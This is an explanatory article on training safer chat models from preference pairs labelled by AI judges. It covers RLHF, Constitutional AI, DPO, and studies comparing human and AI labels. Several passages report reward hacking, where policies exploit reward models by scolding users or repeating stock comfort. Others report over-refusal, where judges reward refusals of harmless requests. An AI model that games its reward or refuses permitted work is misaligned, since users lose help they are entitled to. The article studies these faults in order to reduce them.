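# Training safe behaviour on preference pairs labelled by AI judges

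## Preference training and the AI judge

In preference training, a labeller marks the better of two responses to each prompt, and a language model is then trained to make that response more likely relative to the other. Developers use this method to make chat models more helpful and to keep them from giving dangerous help. The first labellers were people, but since late 2022 developers have increasingly used other language models, known as judges. Preference training on a judge's labels is called reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), even when the method doesn't involve reinforcement learning.

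### Probabilities and imitation

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. At each step it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, given the prompt and the text so far. The probability of a whole response is the product of these numbers:

p(response | prompt) = p(token 1 | prompt) × p(token 2 | prompt, token 1) × …

The probability of a response is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so a response of three tokens with probabilities 0.5, 0.4 and 0.9 has a probability of 0.18. The product is tiny for a response of several hundred tokens, so software adds up logarithms instead. Training depends on whether a response becomes more or less probable than it was. Researchers call the model in training the policy, a term from reinforcement learning, where a policy gives the probability of each action in each situation. Here the prompt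 is the situation and the response is the action.

A model that has only been pretrained on large amounts of text is good at continuing documents but poor at answering people. Lambert (2025) gives an example from Llama 3.1 405B, a large open model, in his textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Asked to complete a sentence about who was president of the United States in 2006, the model named George W. Bush and then went on to write about online gambling law and plant breeders' rights.

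Supervised fine-tuning corrects this by imitation. Engineers collect prompts with good responses, often written by people, and adjust the model to make those responses more probable. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians with the same title as Lambert's book, Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) point out that good demonstrations are expensive and that qualities such as safety, politeness and tone rarely determine a single correct response. Picking the better of two answers is much easier than writing an ideal one, and Lambert makes the same point about AI labellers.

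Training on comparisons can also help where imitation has stopped working. The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) gives an example in *Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on its open Olmo 3 models. Further fine-tuning on responses from another model, Qwen3 32B, made Ai2's reasoning model worse. Responses from Qwen3 32B helped when the engineers paired them with poorer ones from a much smaller model and trained the reasoning model to prefer the better response in each pair.

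### Preference pairs and the Bradley-Terry model

A preference pair is a prompt and two responses, one labelled chosen and the other rejected. Liu and colleagues take an example from PRISM, a public dataset of feedback from 1,500 people in 75 countries. Asked who the South African president is, one model answered "Jacob Zuma". Another named Cyril Ramaphosa and advised checking a recent source, and the labeller preferred that answer.

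The label is only relative. Lambert stresses that the chosen response need not be correct, just better than its alternative. This matters for safety because the judge's label still marks one response as preferred even when both contain dangerous instructions.

To turn such labels into something a computer can fit, most methods use the Bradley-Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952. It supposes that every response has a hidden score r, and that the chance of one response beating another depends only on the gap between their scores:

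P(A beats B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Suppose a user asks how to read a partner's private messages. Response A declines and suggests how to talk to the partner about the worry, and response B explains how to install spyware. If A has a score of 2.0 and B a score of 0.5, the gap is 1.5 and the model predicts that A wins about 82% of comparisons. A gap of zero gives 50%, and a gap of 3 gives about 95%. Adding ten points to both scores doesn't change the prediction, so preference pairs can only be used to measure how good a response is relative to others.

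The formula also assumes that all labellers share the same hidden scores. Human labellers do not, because they differ in expertise, attention and values. A common fix, which Liu and colleagues describe, multiplies the gap between scores by a reliability number for each person. Someone with a reliability of 1 follows the formula above, and someone with 0 picks at random.

### The human-feedback pipeline

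Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) puts these pieces together in three steps.

1. Engineers fine-tune a pretrained model on demonstrations. They keep a frozen copy, the reference model, for later.
2. People compare pairs of responses, and engineers fit a reward model to their labels. This is usually another language model with its output layer replaced by one that produces a single score. Training adjusts it until its scores make the observed labels as probable as possible under the Bradley-Terry formula. In the spyware example, a label in favour of A costs the reward model −ln 0.82, or about 0.2. A label in favour of B would cost it 1.7 and push the two scores towards each other.
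3. The policy writes responses to new prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring responses more probable.

The last step, training the policy to maximise the reward model's score, tends to go wrong without constraints. The reward model has learned from a limited set of responses, and its scores are least reliable on text unlike those responses. The policy can drift towards such text. This is called reward hacking, and according to Liu and colleagues it can produce repetitive, long-winded or stylistically exaggerated answers that score well but that people dislike.

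The standard protection is a penalty for moving away from the reference model. Training maximises, on average over the policy's own responses, the quantity

r(response) − τ × ln(p_policy(response) / p_reference(response))

This term is called the KL penalty because the average of that logarithm is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. τ sets the strength of the penalty. With τ at 0.1, a response that has become ten times more probable than it was under the reference model carries a penalty of about 0.23 points. The policy can still change its behaviour a lot if the reward increases enough to outweigh the penalty. A small τ leaves more room for exploiting the reward model's mistakes, while a large τ keeps the policy close to its starting point, including any bad behaviour it had there.

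Ai2 dropped the penalty from the final reinforcement learning stage of Olmo 3, called this common practice, and reported no over-optimization or instability as a result. But in the reasoning model's version of that stage, about four fifths of the prompts had answers that a program could check, such as mathematics problems or code with tests. The result is therefore weak evidence for dropping the penalty when the target is a learned safety score.

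### Two separate changes

RLAIF changes the second step of this pipeline by having an AI judge, instead of a person, read the prompt and the two responses and decide which is better. The reward model, the penalty and the reinforcement learning can all stay the same. Constitutional AI, which the AI company Anthropic published in 2022, introduced the term and gave the judge written principles to apply. Lee, Phatale and colleagues then found in *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023) that AI labels were about as effective as human ones for summarization and for helpful and harmless dialogue.

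AI judges are attractive largely because they are cheaper than human labellers. Lambert estimates that, as of 2026, a human preference label costs a dollar or more, sometimes above ten dollars, and an AI label less than a cent. At those rates, 125,000 labels cost at least $125,000 from people and under $1,250 from a judge. Lambert's rule of thumb is that human labels have high noise and low bias, while AI labels have low noise and high bias. Careless human mistakes vary, so they partly cancel out over a large dataset, but a judge biased towards some style of answer will favour it in thousands of labels, and the policy will learn that preference.

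Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, changes a different part of the pipeline by removing the reward model and reinforcement learning. The policy trains directly on the pairs, with a loss that compares its probabilities for the chosen and rejected responses with those of the reference model. The calculation is the same whether people or AI judges labelled the pairs.

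So there are two choices to make, and either can go with either:

| | Fit a reward model, then optimise against it | Train directly on the pairs |
|---|---|---|
| **Human labels** | The original RLHF pipeline | DPO on human comparisons, such as the public hh-rlhf dataset |
| **AI labels** | Constitutional AI; the main method of Lee and colleagues | DPO on a judge's labels, as in part of *Olmo 3* |

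Distinguishing the judge's labels from the training objective helps in interpreting results. If a model becomes less safe after DPO training on a judge's labels, the cause may be the labels, the objective, or both. Finding out which requires an experiment that holds one of them fixed.

A judge can also score responses individually instead of comparing pairs. Lee and colleagues had a judge score each response during reinforcement learning and used the score directly as the reward. They found that this worked better than fitting a reward model first. Ai2 does something similar for open-ended chat in Olmo 3, where a judge gives each response a score between 0 and 1.

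### Why safety is a special case

A program can often check answers in mathematics and code without anyone having to express a preference. No such program exists for most safety questions, so developers depend on the judgment of humans or AI models.

Human judgments are particularly hard to collect for safety training. Someone has to read a response full of abuse or instructions for violence in order to reject it, and a useful dataset needs thousands of such responses. Some also need an expert, since a layperson cannot tell whether a recipe for a toxin would work. An AI judge spares people most of this reading, but they still have to check a sample of its labels.

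*Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026), a philosophical paper about human labellers, distinguishes three roles that give their labels different meanings. Labellers may extend the designers' own views to cases the designers have no time to examine. They may supply evidence about whether a response is in fact harmful or about what a community considers harmful. Or they may have some authority to settle the matter, as representatives of the wider population. Designers who want their own policy applied can overrule a label they think is wrong, but they give up some of that freedom if they hand the decision to a representative group.

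A judge that applies its developer's written principles fits naturally into the role of extending the designers' views. It is hard to see how it could have the authority Coyne describes, which depends on a random or representative selection of people. When a judge labels a response "harmful", the label may therefore accurately reflect company policy without establishing what the public would accept.

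The constitution that Anthropic published for its Claude models in January 2026 uses "safe" in yet another sense. It defines "broadly safe" as not undermining appropriate human oversight of AI, and covers avoiding harmful actions separately, under ethics. Experiments with safety preference pairs mostly test whether a model gives a harmful answer to a harmful request, which is narrower than either. Good results on that test provide little evidence of how a model would respond to human attempts to correct it.

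A refusal contains no dangerous information, so a judge told only to pick the less harmful response has no reason to mark it down. When a user asks how to kill a frozen process on a computer, "I can't help with that" is as harmless as the right command. If the judge prefers the refusal in enough pairs like this, the policy learns over-refusal, the habit of turning down harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. The judge's instructions therefore have to cover helpfulness as well, and the prompts have to include requests that should be answered.

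### Who uses AI-labelled preferences now

The largest developers disclose that they use AI-made comparisons but reveal little about how. Anthropic wrote in January 2026 that Claude uses the constitution to produce several kinds of training data, including "rankings of possible responses", which can be used to train later versions. Anthropic did not specify in the announcement how many rankings there are, or whether they train a reward model or are used in a direct objective.

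Reports on open models give more detail. Ai2 ran DPO on about 260,000 pairs for the Instruct version of Olmo 3, which answers without long reasoning. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026), a study of how those pairs affect the model's behaviour, gives the breakdown. GPT-4.1 judged 125,000 of them, choosing among responses from 23 open models. For another 125,000, a fixed rule labelled the large model's response as chosen and the small model's as rejected. The remaining 10,000 were conversations of several turns, which Ai2 also labelled by rule. Ai2 used only rule-labelled pairs in the DPO stage for the reasoning version of Olmo 3, so a model can be trained on AI-written pairs that no judge compared.

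About a tenth of the Instruct prompts, roughly 26,700, came from safety datasets. During DPO, Ai2's average safety score rose only from 89.5 to 89.9 for the 7-billion-parameter model, and fell from 92.1 to 88.9 for the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3.1. These results don't establish how well AI labels work for safety, because Ai2 designed the mix mainly to improve general abilities and an AI judge supplied only half the labels. They do show that a model can receive this kind of training with many safety prompts and still be no safer on its developer's own tests.

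*Jais 2* (2026), a report on a family of Arabic-centred open models, describes a simpler arrangement. The developers collected more than 200,000 pairs covering general conversation, Arabic, mathematics and instruction following, used a "frontier LLM" as the judge, and trained with DPO. They present this stage as a way to make the model safe and helpful, but the gains they attribute to it are in instruction following and a chat evaluation.

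Other developers combine human preference data with feedback from language models, and Lambert lists several of NVIDIA's Nemotron models as examples. In the edition of 29 November 2026, he says the exact balance between human and AI labels in the latest models is still unknown, and reports that many companies regard their human data as a major technical advantage.

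## Constitutional AI and the comparison with human labels

Anthropic trained the first chat model that learned what counts as harmless from another model's labels. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) tried to fix a fault in the company's earlier assistant, which had learned from human labels for both helpfulness and harmlessness. That assistant often answered sensitive questions with "I can't answer that", and a single objectionable message could leave it evasive for the rest of the conversation. The crowdworkers who labelled its training data had rewarded such answers. Correcting the fault with human labels would have required tens of thousands of new ones, whereas an AI judge can relabel a dataset as soon as someone rewrites the judge's instructions.

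### Critique and revision

Bai and colleagues started from a model that Anthropic had trained only to be helpful, so it usually gave harmful answers to harmful requests. They gave it 182,831 prompts meant to provoke such answers. People wrote 42,496 of these, and a pretrained model generated the rest from examples.

In one case, a user asks for help getting into a neighbour's wifi, and the model recommends an app. The engineers then instruct the model to identify anything harmful, unethical or illegal in that answer, and it writes a critique about invading the neighbour's privacy. Next, they instruct it to rewrite the answer without the harmful content. In the new answer, the model advises against the idea and mentions the legal risk. The engineers pair the original prompt with the rewritten answer, leaving out everything in between, to make a new training example.

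They ran four rounds of this on every prompt, each using one of 16 principles chosen at random. Many of the principles concerned harm in general, and others targeted a particular kind. They then fine-tuned a pretrained model on the revisions from all four rounds, mixed with ordinary helpful answers to keep it helpful. Reinforcement learning could then start from a model that already wrote mostly acceptable answers.

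Bai and colleagues found many of the critiques inaccurate or overstated, but the revisions were generally less harmful than the original answers, and the first revision removed most of the harm. Critiques helped small models but made almost no difference for large ones. The team also found that a longer list of principles made the revisions more varied but didn't raise the harmlessness score.

### From principles to labels

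Next, the fine-tuned model wrote two responses to each prompt, and a judge compared them. The judge was a pretrained model with no chat training, so the engineers posed the task as a multiple-choice question. Its input contained a few worked examples, the conversation, one principle and the two responses marked (A) and (B), followed by "The answer is:". The engineers again drew the principle at random from a set of 16. Under one of them, the judge was to pick the less harmful response, the one "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person" would more likely say.

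The engineers read off the probabilities that the judge assigns to A and B as the next piece of text, so the judge doesn't have to write out a verdict. They then rescale the two probabilities to add up to one. If A has a probability of 0.45 and B has 0.15, the label is 75% for A. This is called a soft label, and it records the judge's confidence, while a hard label would record only that A was more probable.

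Bai and colleagues combined the 182,831 AI labels with 135,296 human comparisons for helpfulness, trained a single reward model on both, and used it for reinforcement learning. People supplied about 43% of the comparisons, but none of those about harm.

Soft labels worked much better than hard ones. The team suspects this is because the judge was fairly well calibrated, meaning that when it gave an answer 70%, it was right about 70% of the time. It was poorly calibrated when it reasoned step by step before answering, because the reasoning usually ended by naming a winner and the probability that followed was close to 0 or 1. Limiting these labels to between 20% and 80% helped slightly, and a limit of 40% to 60% helped more. Under the tighter limit, a verdict of 99% for A becomes 60% in the training data, which also caps how far apart training pushes the two scores. Models trained without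 any limit on the labels gave more extreme answers.

### Anthropic's results

Bai and colleagues also tested whether a language model could judge responses. They used 438 pairs for which Anthropic's researchers had decided which response was better. Models already got well over 90% of the 221 pairs from earlier work right, so the team wrote 217 harder ones. These were mostly about subtle harms, and in some the judge should prefer a harmless and helpful answer to an evasive one.

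Accuracy on the 438 pairs rose with model size. Step-by-step reasoning improved the larger models considerably, and averaging five reasoned answers added a little more. The best results, at 52 billion parameters, approached those of reward models trained on several hundred thousand human labels. The researchers decided which answers were correct, so a high score means agreement with Anthropic about what is harmful.

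Crowdworkers evaluated the trained models by holding open-ended conversations and choosing between two models' replies at each turn. The team converted 8,135 harmlessness comparisons and 10,274 helpfulness comparisons into Elo scores, which are Bradley-Terry scores in different units. A 100-point lead predicts winning about 64% of comparisons. The constitutional models scored significantly higher on harmlessness than the models trained on human labels, and they were less harmful at a given level of helpfulness. Labels from step-by-step reasoning made the policy slightly more harmless and slightly less helpful.

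The comparison with the human-feedback model, however, is an unfair test of the labels. Bai and colleagues told raters to prefer the less evasive of two equally harmless answers. The human-feedback model had learned from older labels, which Anthropic had collected without that instruction, so raters marked it down for evasiveness that those labels had probably rewarded. Its harmlessness score fell late in training, and the team suspects the new instruction was the cause. On a separate measure, in which a model predicted how people would rate the harmfulness of each conversation on a scale from 0 to 4, the human-feedback and constitutional models both became steadily less harmful.

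Another difference is that the constitutional models had already trained on the revisions when reinforcement learning began, while the human-feedback models started from a pretrained model. The Elo scores are therefore evidence for the whole method, including its clearer instructions about evasion, but they don't show whether an AI judge labels better than people given the same instructions.

Training for too long led to a form of reward hacking in which the models scolded users, or added stock comfort such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for" to most answers to harmful prompts. One answer to a question about white superiority rejects the idea and then tells the user, "You are valued and worthy exactly as you are." The team rewrote some principles to discourage accusatory answers and thought the behaviour improved, but they judged this by reading samples.

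### The same pairs with different labels

Lee and colleagues at Google ran the missing controlled comparison of human and AI labels. They took Anthropic's public harmlessness dataset, which has more than 40,000 training pairs with human labels, and had PaLM 2 Large relabel the pairs. They fitted one reward model to each set of labels and trained the same small policy, PaLM 2 Extra-Small, separately with each reward model. Human raters then marked individual responses as harmless or harmful. The team repeated the experiment for summaries and helpful dialogue, where raters ranked the responses instead.

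| Human evaluation | Starting model | Trained on human labels | Trained on AI labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responses rated harmless | 64% | 76% | 88% |
| The same, adjusted for response length | 64% | 78% | 91% |
| Summaries preferred to the starting model's | – | 73% | 71% |
| Helpful replies preferred to the starting model's | – | 64% | 63% |

Training on AI labels and training on human labels gave statistically indistinguishable results for summaries and helpfulness. For harmlessness, AI labels gave clearly better results, even though the reward model trained on them agreed slightly less often with held-out human labels than the one trained on human labels (69.7% against 72.1%). Evidently, a reward model that matches crowdworkers' labels more closely does not always produce answers that other people judge more harmless.

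Ties may be part of the explanation, though Lee and colleagues didn't test this. They asked for separate ratings of harmlessness because many responses were equally safe and hard to rank. If the training pairs had the same problem, many of the human labels were close to random, while a judge giving soft labels could record such a pair as 50–50.

Refusals also count as harmless, so the 12-point lead over human labels may include some over-refusal.

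Two further experiments tested whether the judge has to be larger than the policy. With PaLM 2 Extra-Small as both judge and policy, raters preferred the trained model's summaries to the starting model's 68% of the time, against 71% with the large judge, a difference that was not statistically significant. Using the small judge's scores directly as the reward raised the figure for summaries to 74%. The same method reached 66% for helpful dialogue, even though the judge was the same model as the untrained policy. Lee and colleagues didn't run either experiment for harmlessness, so their safety result depends on a judge much larger than the policy.

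### Whether a stronger judge explains the gain

If the judge is much better than the policy, it may be simpler to have the judge write answers and train the policy to imitate them. Sharma, Keh and colleagues found that, for instruction following, this worked at least as well as using the judge to label preference pairs (*A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models*, 2024).

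Developers of many open models at the time first fine-tuned them on answers from GPT-3.5, then trained them on preferences from GPT-4, a stronger model. Sharma and colleagues reproduced this setup with several families of open models, including Llama, Mistral and Yi. They fine-tuned each model on GPT-3.5's answers to a tenth of the prompts and ran DPO on GPT-4's labels for the rest. Each preference pair contained one answer from GPT-3.5 and one from the model being trained. They evaluated the models with AlpacaEval, in which GPT-4 compared each model's answers to 805 instructions with those of an older OpenAI model.

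DPO usually raised the win rate by more than ten percentage points over imitating GPT-3.5 alone. But imitating GPT-4's answers to all the prompts, with no preference training, did as well or better for every model. When the researchers used GPT-4 for both the demonstrations and the labels, DPO added little or nothing. The pattern was the same with Claude in place of GPT-4. AlpacaEval should have favoured DPO, since GPT-4 both labelled the training pairs and graded the test.

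The researchers illustrate a possible cause with a toy problem that has 100 possible answers of known quality. A weak student mostly produces answers around the 40th percentile, and a teacher produces answers around the 80th. Preference training can only promote the better of the student's own answers, few of which are good. By imitating the teacher, the student can learn answers it would almost never have produced itself.

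Sharma and colleagues limited their claim to instruction following, and it may apply less to harmlessness. For many dangerous requests, a safe answer is a short refusal with an explanation. Even a weak model can write one, so its response pairs will often include an answer worth promoting. The exceptions are requests that need a careful partial answer, such as a medical question whose answer could be used to cause harm. A weak model may never produce the right response to these.

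In Constitutional AI, Anthropic used its own models both to write the revisions and to judge the pairs, with no stronger outside model. Reinforcement learning on the judge's labels still made the policy significantly more harmless than training it to imitate the revisions had. The raters' instruction about evasion applied to both the reinforcement learning model and the one that imitated revisions, so this comparison is more reliable than the one with human feedback.

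The criticism applies more strongly to the results of Lee and colleagues. Their small policy might have reached a harmless rate of 88% by imitating PaLM 2 Large's answers to the same prompts, but they didn't test this. If it had, preference training would be an unnecessarily complicated way to reach that rate, though their finding that AI labels beat human ones would still hold, because both policies began from the same model. A direct test would use one strong model both to write the answers for imitation and to label the preference pairs, with the same harmful and harmless prompts, and compare attack success and over-refusal after each kind of training.

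*Your Weak LLM is Secretly a Strong Teacher for Alignment* (2024) questions the need for a strong judge, arguing that the most capable models do not necessarily give much better feedback. It proposes training a weak model on a limited set of labelled pairs and having it label the rest. The summarization result with a same-size judge is consistent with this view.

### Replications on small open models

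*Constitution or Collapse?* (Zhang, 2025) repeated both stages on Llama 3-8B, a model about a sixth the size of Anthropic's, and replaced reinforcement learning with DPO. Zhang first taught the model to hold conversations by training it on GPT-4's answers to ordinary instructions, then trained it on 10,000 of its own revised responses and about 5,000 preference pairs labelled by GPT-4o. Zhang discarded the 3% of pairs for which GPT-4o failed to choose a response.

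The attack success rate on HEx-PHI, a set of harmful requests, fell from 71% to 42%. The average score on MT-Bench, a test of two-turn conversations, fell from 6.05 to 5.46 out of ten, with most of the loss in the second turn. Zhang compared only the model before both stages with the model after them, so it's unclear how much of the drop in attack success came from the revisions and how much from the preference pairs.

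Some of the final model's outputs ended in a loop, wishing the user a great day again and again. Zhang traced this to repeated emojis in the revisions, which the small model had learned to imitate, and recommended cleaning the revisions before training on them. Zhang attributed the loss of helpfulness to the model declining toxic questions, but the loops are at least as likely a cause, because MT-Bench consists of ordinary tasks such as writing and mathematics.

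One of Zhang's examples shows how a narrow principle can produce over-refusal. A user asks a historical question about which bank robbers got away with it. One candidate response declines to give any information. The other begins by calling bank robbery a serious crime and warning against celebrating it. GPT-4o chose the refusal under a principle of picking the less harmful response in terms of toxicity, racism, sexism and social bias, though none of these was at issue.

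Chacón Menke and Tan (2025), in *How Effective Is Constitutional AI in Small LLMs?*, tested only critique and revision, with no training, on four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. They disabled each model's refusals by removing the direction in its activations that produces them, then gave it 90 harmful prompts from the HarmBench test set. Revision greatly reduced harmful answers from the two Llama-based models. Gemma 2 and Qwen2.5 improved little because they often failed to detect the harm, and some critiques even suggested ways to improve a harmful answer.

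Removing the refusals had done other damage to Qwen2.5, which complicates the comparison. Its accuracy on yes-or-no questions about everyday morality fell from 73.7% to 53.7%, close to chance, but it still did fairly well on multiple-choice questions about safety. A small model may therefore be able to judge preference pairs, which only requires choosing the safer of two responses, even when it can't write a useful critique.

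### Combining many AI labels with a few human ones

Lee and colleagues found no benefit from pooling human and AI labels. They trained a reward model on both kinds of label for summaries, and the resulting policy beat the starting model 71% of the time, compared with 74% when they used human labels alone. The difference was not statistically significant.

Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *RLTHF*, got better results by sending people only the pairs that the judge had probably mislabelled. Their procedure has four steps:

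1. GPT-4o labels every pair.
2. The engineers fit a reward model to those labels and sort the pairs by how strongly its scores agree with the label. Pairs that follow the general pattern rise to the top, and probable mistakes sink to the bottom.
3. Software reverses the labels that the reward model contradicts most strongly. People label the next group up, where the right answer is less clear.
4. The engineers fit a new reward model to the human labels, which they repeat in the data to give them more weight, and to the AI labels from the top of the list. Then they sort again.

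On hh-rlhf, Anthropic's public dataset of helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons, this raised agreement with held-out human labels from 74.7% to 89.6%, using human labels for only 6% of the pairs. Agreement was still about 75% after five rounds with no human labels.

The researchers then had the final reward model relabel the whole dataset and trained a policy on it with DPO. They also trained policies on three other sets of labels, and had Claude 3.5 Sonnet compare each policy with the model before DPO. GPT-4o's labels alone gave a win rate of 49.2%, no better than skipping DPO. Adding human labels for a random 6% of pairs gave 52.5%, human labels for every pair gave 55.7%, and the targeted mixture gave 58.1%. Xu and colleagues think the mixture beat the full human set because their method filtered out noisy human labels.

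GPT-4o's labels failed, while PaLM 2's succeeded. The experiments used different judges and training methods, and Claude compared overall quality, while Google's raters marked harmlessness. Both teams used the same kind of measure for summaries, and in each study AI labels came within two points of human ones. AI labels can therefore fail for general dialogue, but the result from Xu and colleagues does not include a separate estimate for safety.

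A few human labels can also guide the labelling of the rest of the data. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), a project to build reward models, retrieved human-labelled pairs similar to each new one and put them in the judges' prompt as examples. *Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation* (2026) used probes, small classifiers that read a model's internal activations, to extend a few human labels to a larger part of hh-rlhf. It compared the results with training on 50,000 original labels, a hundred times as many. In a small human evaluation, models trained on the probes' labels beat those trained on the original labels when both used IPO, a variant of DPO. With DPO itself they lost, though they clearly beat models trained on random labels. The study found that DPO was the most sensitive to labelling errors of the methods it tested, so using fewer human labels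 may do more harm with DPO than with other objectives.

### When human labels are still needed

For some safety judgments, a large number of AI labels is already better than a smaller number of human ones. In *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026), researchers trained classifiers to detect hate speech in a collection of TikTok posts. Classifiers trained on GPT-5.2's labels for the whole collection considerably outperformed those trained on human labels for part of it, at about a tenth of the cost. Labels from Qwen3.5, an open model, matched the human ones. The researchers asked the models and the human labellers the same two questions. Classifying posts is simpler than comparing two responses, but the result makes human labelling hard to defend as a default.

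People are most useful where the AI judge is unsure. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, had an AI system and groups of people check 1,918 factual sentences. The AI was right 87.7% of the time and the human majority 80.6%. On the 280 sentences where the AI was least confident, its accuracy fell to 60.5%, while people reached 71.3%. Handing those sentences to people raised overall accuracy to 89.3%, and giving the people search results and evidence, without the AI's opinion, raised it to 91.3%. When people also saw the AI's verdict and confidence, they relied on the AI too much. The task was fact-checking, so this division of labour still needs to be tested on judgements of harmfulness.

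A judge's confidence won't identify its confident errors, which are likely in languages and cultures that its training covers less well. For *IndicSafe* (2026), a safety benchmark for South Asian languages, 18 bilingual annotators checked 3,000 of GPT-4o's verdicts. Agreement was 0.64 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. The researchers attribute many of the differences to borderline cases, but giving partial credit for near misses raised kappa only to 0.67. *Beyond English and Evasion* (2026), which introduces a Chinese safety benchmark, reports that language models often misclassify prompts with a hedging tone and struggle to reproduce the ways Chinese users disguise harmful requests. It argues for human labels partly because the same class of models now writes the training data, builds the tests and grades the answers.

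AI labels need similar care in subjects that depend on specialist knowledge. *HRLAIF* (2024), which introduces a variant of RLAIF, found that AI labels were less accurate for certain types of task, and that this left the reward model unable to judge whether answers were correct. This matters in safety work when the harm depends on a fact, such as whether a dose is lethal. Lee and colleagues themselves say that trained human experts should remain the standard in medicine, law and employment.

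This evidence best supports using human labels for the kinds of pairs on which people are more accurate than the judge, and AI labels for the rest. To identify those kinds, developers can have qualified people decide the right answers for a sample of pairs from each language and subject, including pairs on which the judge was confident. They can then score both the judge and their ordinary labellers against those answers. If the labellers are no more accurate than the judge on a subject, paying them for more labels on it won't help, and the developer needs experts or clearer principles.

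## Choosing the prompts and the responses to compare

DPO usually trains the policy only on pairs that its developers collected beforehand. The developers must choose the prompts and the models that will answer them before instructing a judge.

### Harmful, borderline and harmless prompts

A safety dataset needs harmful prompts, because these produce dangerous answers for the judge to reject. It also needs harmless ones, so that the policy doesn't learn to refuse everything. Borderline prompts test the distinction between the two. Some only sound dangerous, like the question about killing a frozen process. Others mix a reasonable request with a harmful one, and a good response helps with the first and declines the second.

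Adding more prompts of one kind does not guarantee better results on tasks of that kind. When Ai2 increased the share of code prompts in its DPO data for *Olmo 3*, scores on code benchmarks fell. Ai2 points out that the policy learns from the difference between the two responses in a pair, and the mix of prompts does not determine how large that difference is.

For a harmful prompt, a useful pair has one safe answer and one unsafe answer. If the policy answers a prompt safely 95% of the time, two samples will differ in safety only 9.5% of the time (2 × 0.95 × 0.05). The model learns nothing about safety from a pair of refusals, and training on such a pair with DPO can even make the model less safe. Drawing eight samples raises the chance of getting at least one safe and one unsafe answer to 34%.

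*Explaining and Breaking the Safety-Helpfulness Ceiling via Preference Dimensional Expansion* (2026) describes how to build borderline prompts with this contrast. The researchers combine a difficult safety prompt with a random ordinary request and generate four natural-sounding versions of the combination. The policy answers each version eight times. The researchers evaluate the answers with a safety classifier and a reward model, then discard any version whose answers are all safe or all unsafe. They keep the remaining version with the largest reward gap between its best safe answer and its worst unsafe answer, and use those two answers as the preference pair. *Can Safety Emerge from Weak Supervision?* (2026) similarly keeps a prompt only if the sampled responses vary enough in helpfulness or safety.

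These filters also remove the prompts that the policy always answers dangerously, where it most needs to improve. For those prompts, developers have to get a safe response from another model or have the policy revise its own answer, as in Constitutional AI.

### Who wrote and labelled the public datasets

Developers can sample both responses from the policy, pair a stronger model's answer with the policy's own, or draw on a pool of many models. According to *Icon²* (2025), developers commonly take all the responses from one model with the same system prompt and sampling settings. Changing any of these can introduce superficial differences in the text. A model told to be helpful may write "I'm happy to help!" in every answer, and a policy trained to prefer those answers may learn to repeat the phrase without becoming more helpful.

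The best-known public datasets differ in who wrote the responses and who labelled them. Most of the details below come from *More is Less* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2025).

| Dataset | Who wrote the responses | Who chose the better one |
|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF, harmlessness part | Mainly one 52-billion-parameter Anthropic model | People |
| BeaverTails | One 7-billion-parameter model, Alpaca | People |
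| PKU-SafeRLHF | Several models derived from Alpaca | People |
| UltraFeedback | Four models per prompt, from a pool of 17 | An AI judge |
| orca_dpo_pairs | GPT-4 and a 13-billion-parameter Llama model | Nobody: GPT-4's answer is always the chosen one |

UltraFeedback was labelled by AI, although Wang and colleagues mistakenly call it human-labelled. Its title describes it as AI feedback, and *SpecAlign* (2026) lists it among synthetic datasets. It covers general requests, while HH-RLHF's harmlessness part, BeaverTails and PKU-SafeRLHF were made for safety.

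A developer who wants AI labels can keep a dataset's responses and replace its labels, as Lee and colleagues did with Anthropic's harmlessness data. They fitted a reward model first, so their policy never trained on those responses directly. DPO would have trained the policy on them, and the responses in older safety datasets come from models much weaker than current ones. A developer can instead keep only the prompts and collect new responses, but the prompts also go out of date. *SpecAlign* notes that BeaverTails and PKU-SafeRLHF rely on fixed lists of harm types, which leaves gaps as new attacks appear.

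### Seven ways of building safety pairs

Wang and colleagues tested how much the choice of writer matters. They used six models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, two each from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families, and fine-tuned each on 50,000 examples from UltraFeedback and 50,000 from PKU-SafeRLHF. They then built preference pairs for 10,000 PKU-SafeRLHF prompts in seven ways and ran DPO separately on each set.

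The safety test used the same 100 harmful requests from the AdvBench test set for every trained model. GPT-4o scored each answer from 1 to 5 for harmfulness, and only a 5 counted as a successful attack.

| Chosen response | Rejected response | Attack success, Llama 3.1 8B | Average of six models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy's own, ranked best by a reward model | Policy's own, ranked worst | 16% | 14% |
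| Best from a pool of 11 models | Worst from the same pool | 30% | 22% |
| Preferred by people in PKU-SafeRLHF | The dataset's other response | 27% | 26% |
| Best from a pool of the six small models | Worst from the same pool | 26% | 28% |
| GPT-4o's | Policy's own | 56% | 54% |
| A larger open model's | Policy's own | 50% | 55% |
| Preferred by people in PKU-SafeRLHF | Policy's own | 64% | 57% |

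Self-generated pairs gave the lowest attack success rate for all six models. Pairing an outside response with the policy's own was always the worst method. Wang and colleagues repeated the experiment with 10,000 prompts from HH-RLHF and again found that self-generated pairs produced the safest models.

With only 100 test requests, the gap between 16% and 27% for Llama 3.1 could conceivably be due to chance, but the gap between 16% and 56% is too large for that. Six models showed the same ordering, which makes the smaller gap more believable. The advantage over the 11-model pool is less certain, because the pool did as well or better for every model on a cruder measure that looks for refusal phrases.

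Wang and colleagues also don't report attack success before DPO, so we can't tell whether the GPT-4o pairs made the models less safe or only failed to make them safer. They didn't test for over-refusal either, so a model that refused every request would have had a perfect score.

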